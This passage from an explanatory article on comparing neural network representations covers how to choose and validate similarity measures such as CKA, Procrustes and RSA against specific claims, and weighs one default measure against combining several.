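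Both questions can also be answered more directly. If we have both models' outputs, we can count their disagreements. If we know the shortcut, we can randomise it and see how far accuracy falls, which is how Klabunde and colleagues checked their groups. A similarity score is more useful for questions we can't answer from outputs, such as how a hidden layer changed during training or whether two models differ in some way nobody has thought to test.

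### A procedure for choosing

**1. Stating the claim.** The claim "These networks will usually predict the same class on customer reviews" specifies both the behaviour and the inputs, whereas "These networks are similar" is too vague to validate.

**2. Pick a test whose assumption fits the claim.** The table gives some examples.

| Claim | Suitable test | What must be true for the test to work |
|---|---|---|
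| Two networks often predict different classes | Correlation with disagreement | The differences arise before the final classifier |
| Two networks rely on different features | Groups trained with shortcuts of different strength | Networks in the same group use the same features |
| One network memorised its labels and the other did not | Groups trained on correct and random labels | Networks that memorise have something in common |
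| Two layers play the same role | Matching layers across seeds | Layers at the same depth correspond |
| A direction has the same effect in two networks | Transferring perturbations | Deliberately wrong maps fail |

**3. Validation should use models and data similar to those being studied.** Aligned cosine similarity has the best mean rank of all 24 measures on BERT and SST-2, and it comes first in the random-label test there with a score of 0.99. In the same kind of test on ResNet18, it scores 0.45 and comes 23rd. If no published test covers a similar model, the researcher has to train enough networks for a new test, for example fifteen for three groups of five. *ReSi*'s code and trained models are public, so adding a measure to it requires no new training. The measures' running times differ by orders of magnitude, and Klabunde and colleagues had to leave out some language results for two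 topological measures that took too long to compute.

**4. Report a second measure with different invariances.** In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues say that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. When it isn't obvious which changes those are, a second measure can help. It adds little if it ignores the same things as the first. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. The following pairs are more informative:

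- **CKA and soft matching.** If CKA is high and soft matching, which is sensitive to rotation, is low, the networks may arrange the inputs alike but distribute the information differently among their neurons.
- **Procrustes with and without normalisation.** If only the normalised version finds two representations close, they differ mainly in the overall size of their activations.
- **CKA and mean CCA.** If mean CCA is high and CKA is low, the layers probably contain the same directions at different strengths, as in the earlier example with inflated directions.

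Researchers should choose both measures before seeing the scores for the networks they are studying. Otherwise, they could too easily report whichever pair supports their claim.

**5. What a conflict means.** A measure may pass a test based on designed groups and fail one based on predictions, or the reverse. These results don't contradict each other if the models in the two tests varied in different ways. For example, RSM norm difference predicts output differences poorly, but it separates BERT models trained on random labels from the others, so it is still useful for detecting memorisation.

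If a measure fails the test that matches the claim, passing another test doesn't make up for it. The next step is to check whether another measure passed the test it failed. Aligned cosine similarity passed on BERT with random labels, so the groups don't explain Jaccard's low score there.

Conflicts can also arise for a single pair of networks. Two networks can have similar outputs but dissimilar representations, for the reasons given earlier. But if their outputs differ greatly and their final classifiers don't account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey. A measure that still gives high similarity at every layer is probably insensitive to a difference that matters.

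### One general measure or several

This procedure assumes that the best measure depends on the purpose. Ding and colleagues instead looked for one measure that does well across many kinds of behaviour and favoured Procrustes for its consistency.

A general measure is useful because researchers often compare networks without knowing how they differ, so they have no specific claim to match to a test. Results from different studies are also easier to compare if everyone uses the same measure. Ding and colleagues warn about "too many researcher degrees of freedom", and a fixed default leaves less room to pick a convenient measure afterwards.

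The evidence for Procrustes as that default is modest. Ding and colleagues compared it with only a few other measures, and all their tests used some form of accuracy. They acknowledge covering only a handful of model variations and behaviours, and suggest adding networks with different architectures or trained on shuffled labels. *ReSi* later included random labels and a wider range of architectures. Its results support the claim that Procrustes is consistent, but a consistent measure can still work poorly for a particular purpose. On BERT and SST-2, Procrustes ranks between second and sixteenth across the six tests. It scores 0.49 on random labels, where the best measure scores 0.99, and 0.43 on shortcuts.

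Klabunde and colleagues conclude from such results that researchers should choose measures to suit the task and may need to develop specialised ones. This position is stronger when there is a specific claim to test, but a measure chosen to detect one known difference may miss others, and each new purpose requires its own validation.

Wu and colleagues propose combining measures instead, using the merging procedure described earlier. The merged scores separated their families of image models with a d′ of 12.42, about three times the value for the best single measure. Averaging the measures' scores did not give this improvement. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes what each measure contributes and keeps the noise.

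Fusion has drawbacks that the higher d′ doesn't reflect. The method relies on each model's five nearest neighbours, so adding a model to the collection can change the fused similarity of two others. It is also no use to someone who has only two networks. The result depends on the choice of measures too. Wu and colleagues combined seven, including both RSA and linear CKA, so the property these two share had more influence than it would have had if only one were included.

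A fused score is also harder to interpret. In Wu and colleagues' results, all image models trained without labels formed one cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. The fused scores alone can't show whether these models share an overall arrangement of the inputs, similar individual neurons or both. Wu and colleagues say that fusion does not replace the individual measures, because researchers still need them to find out which properties make models similar. Fusion is therefore best suited to sorting a large collection of models into groups.
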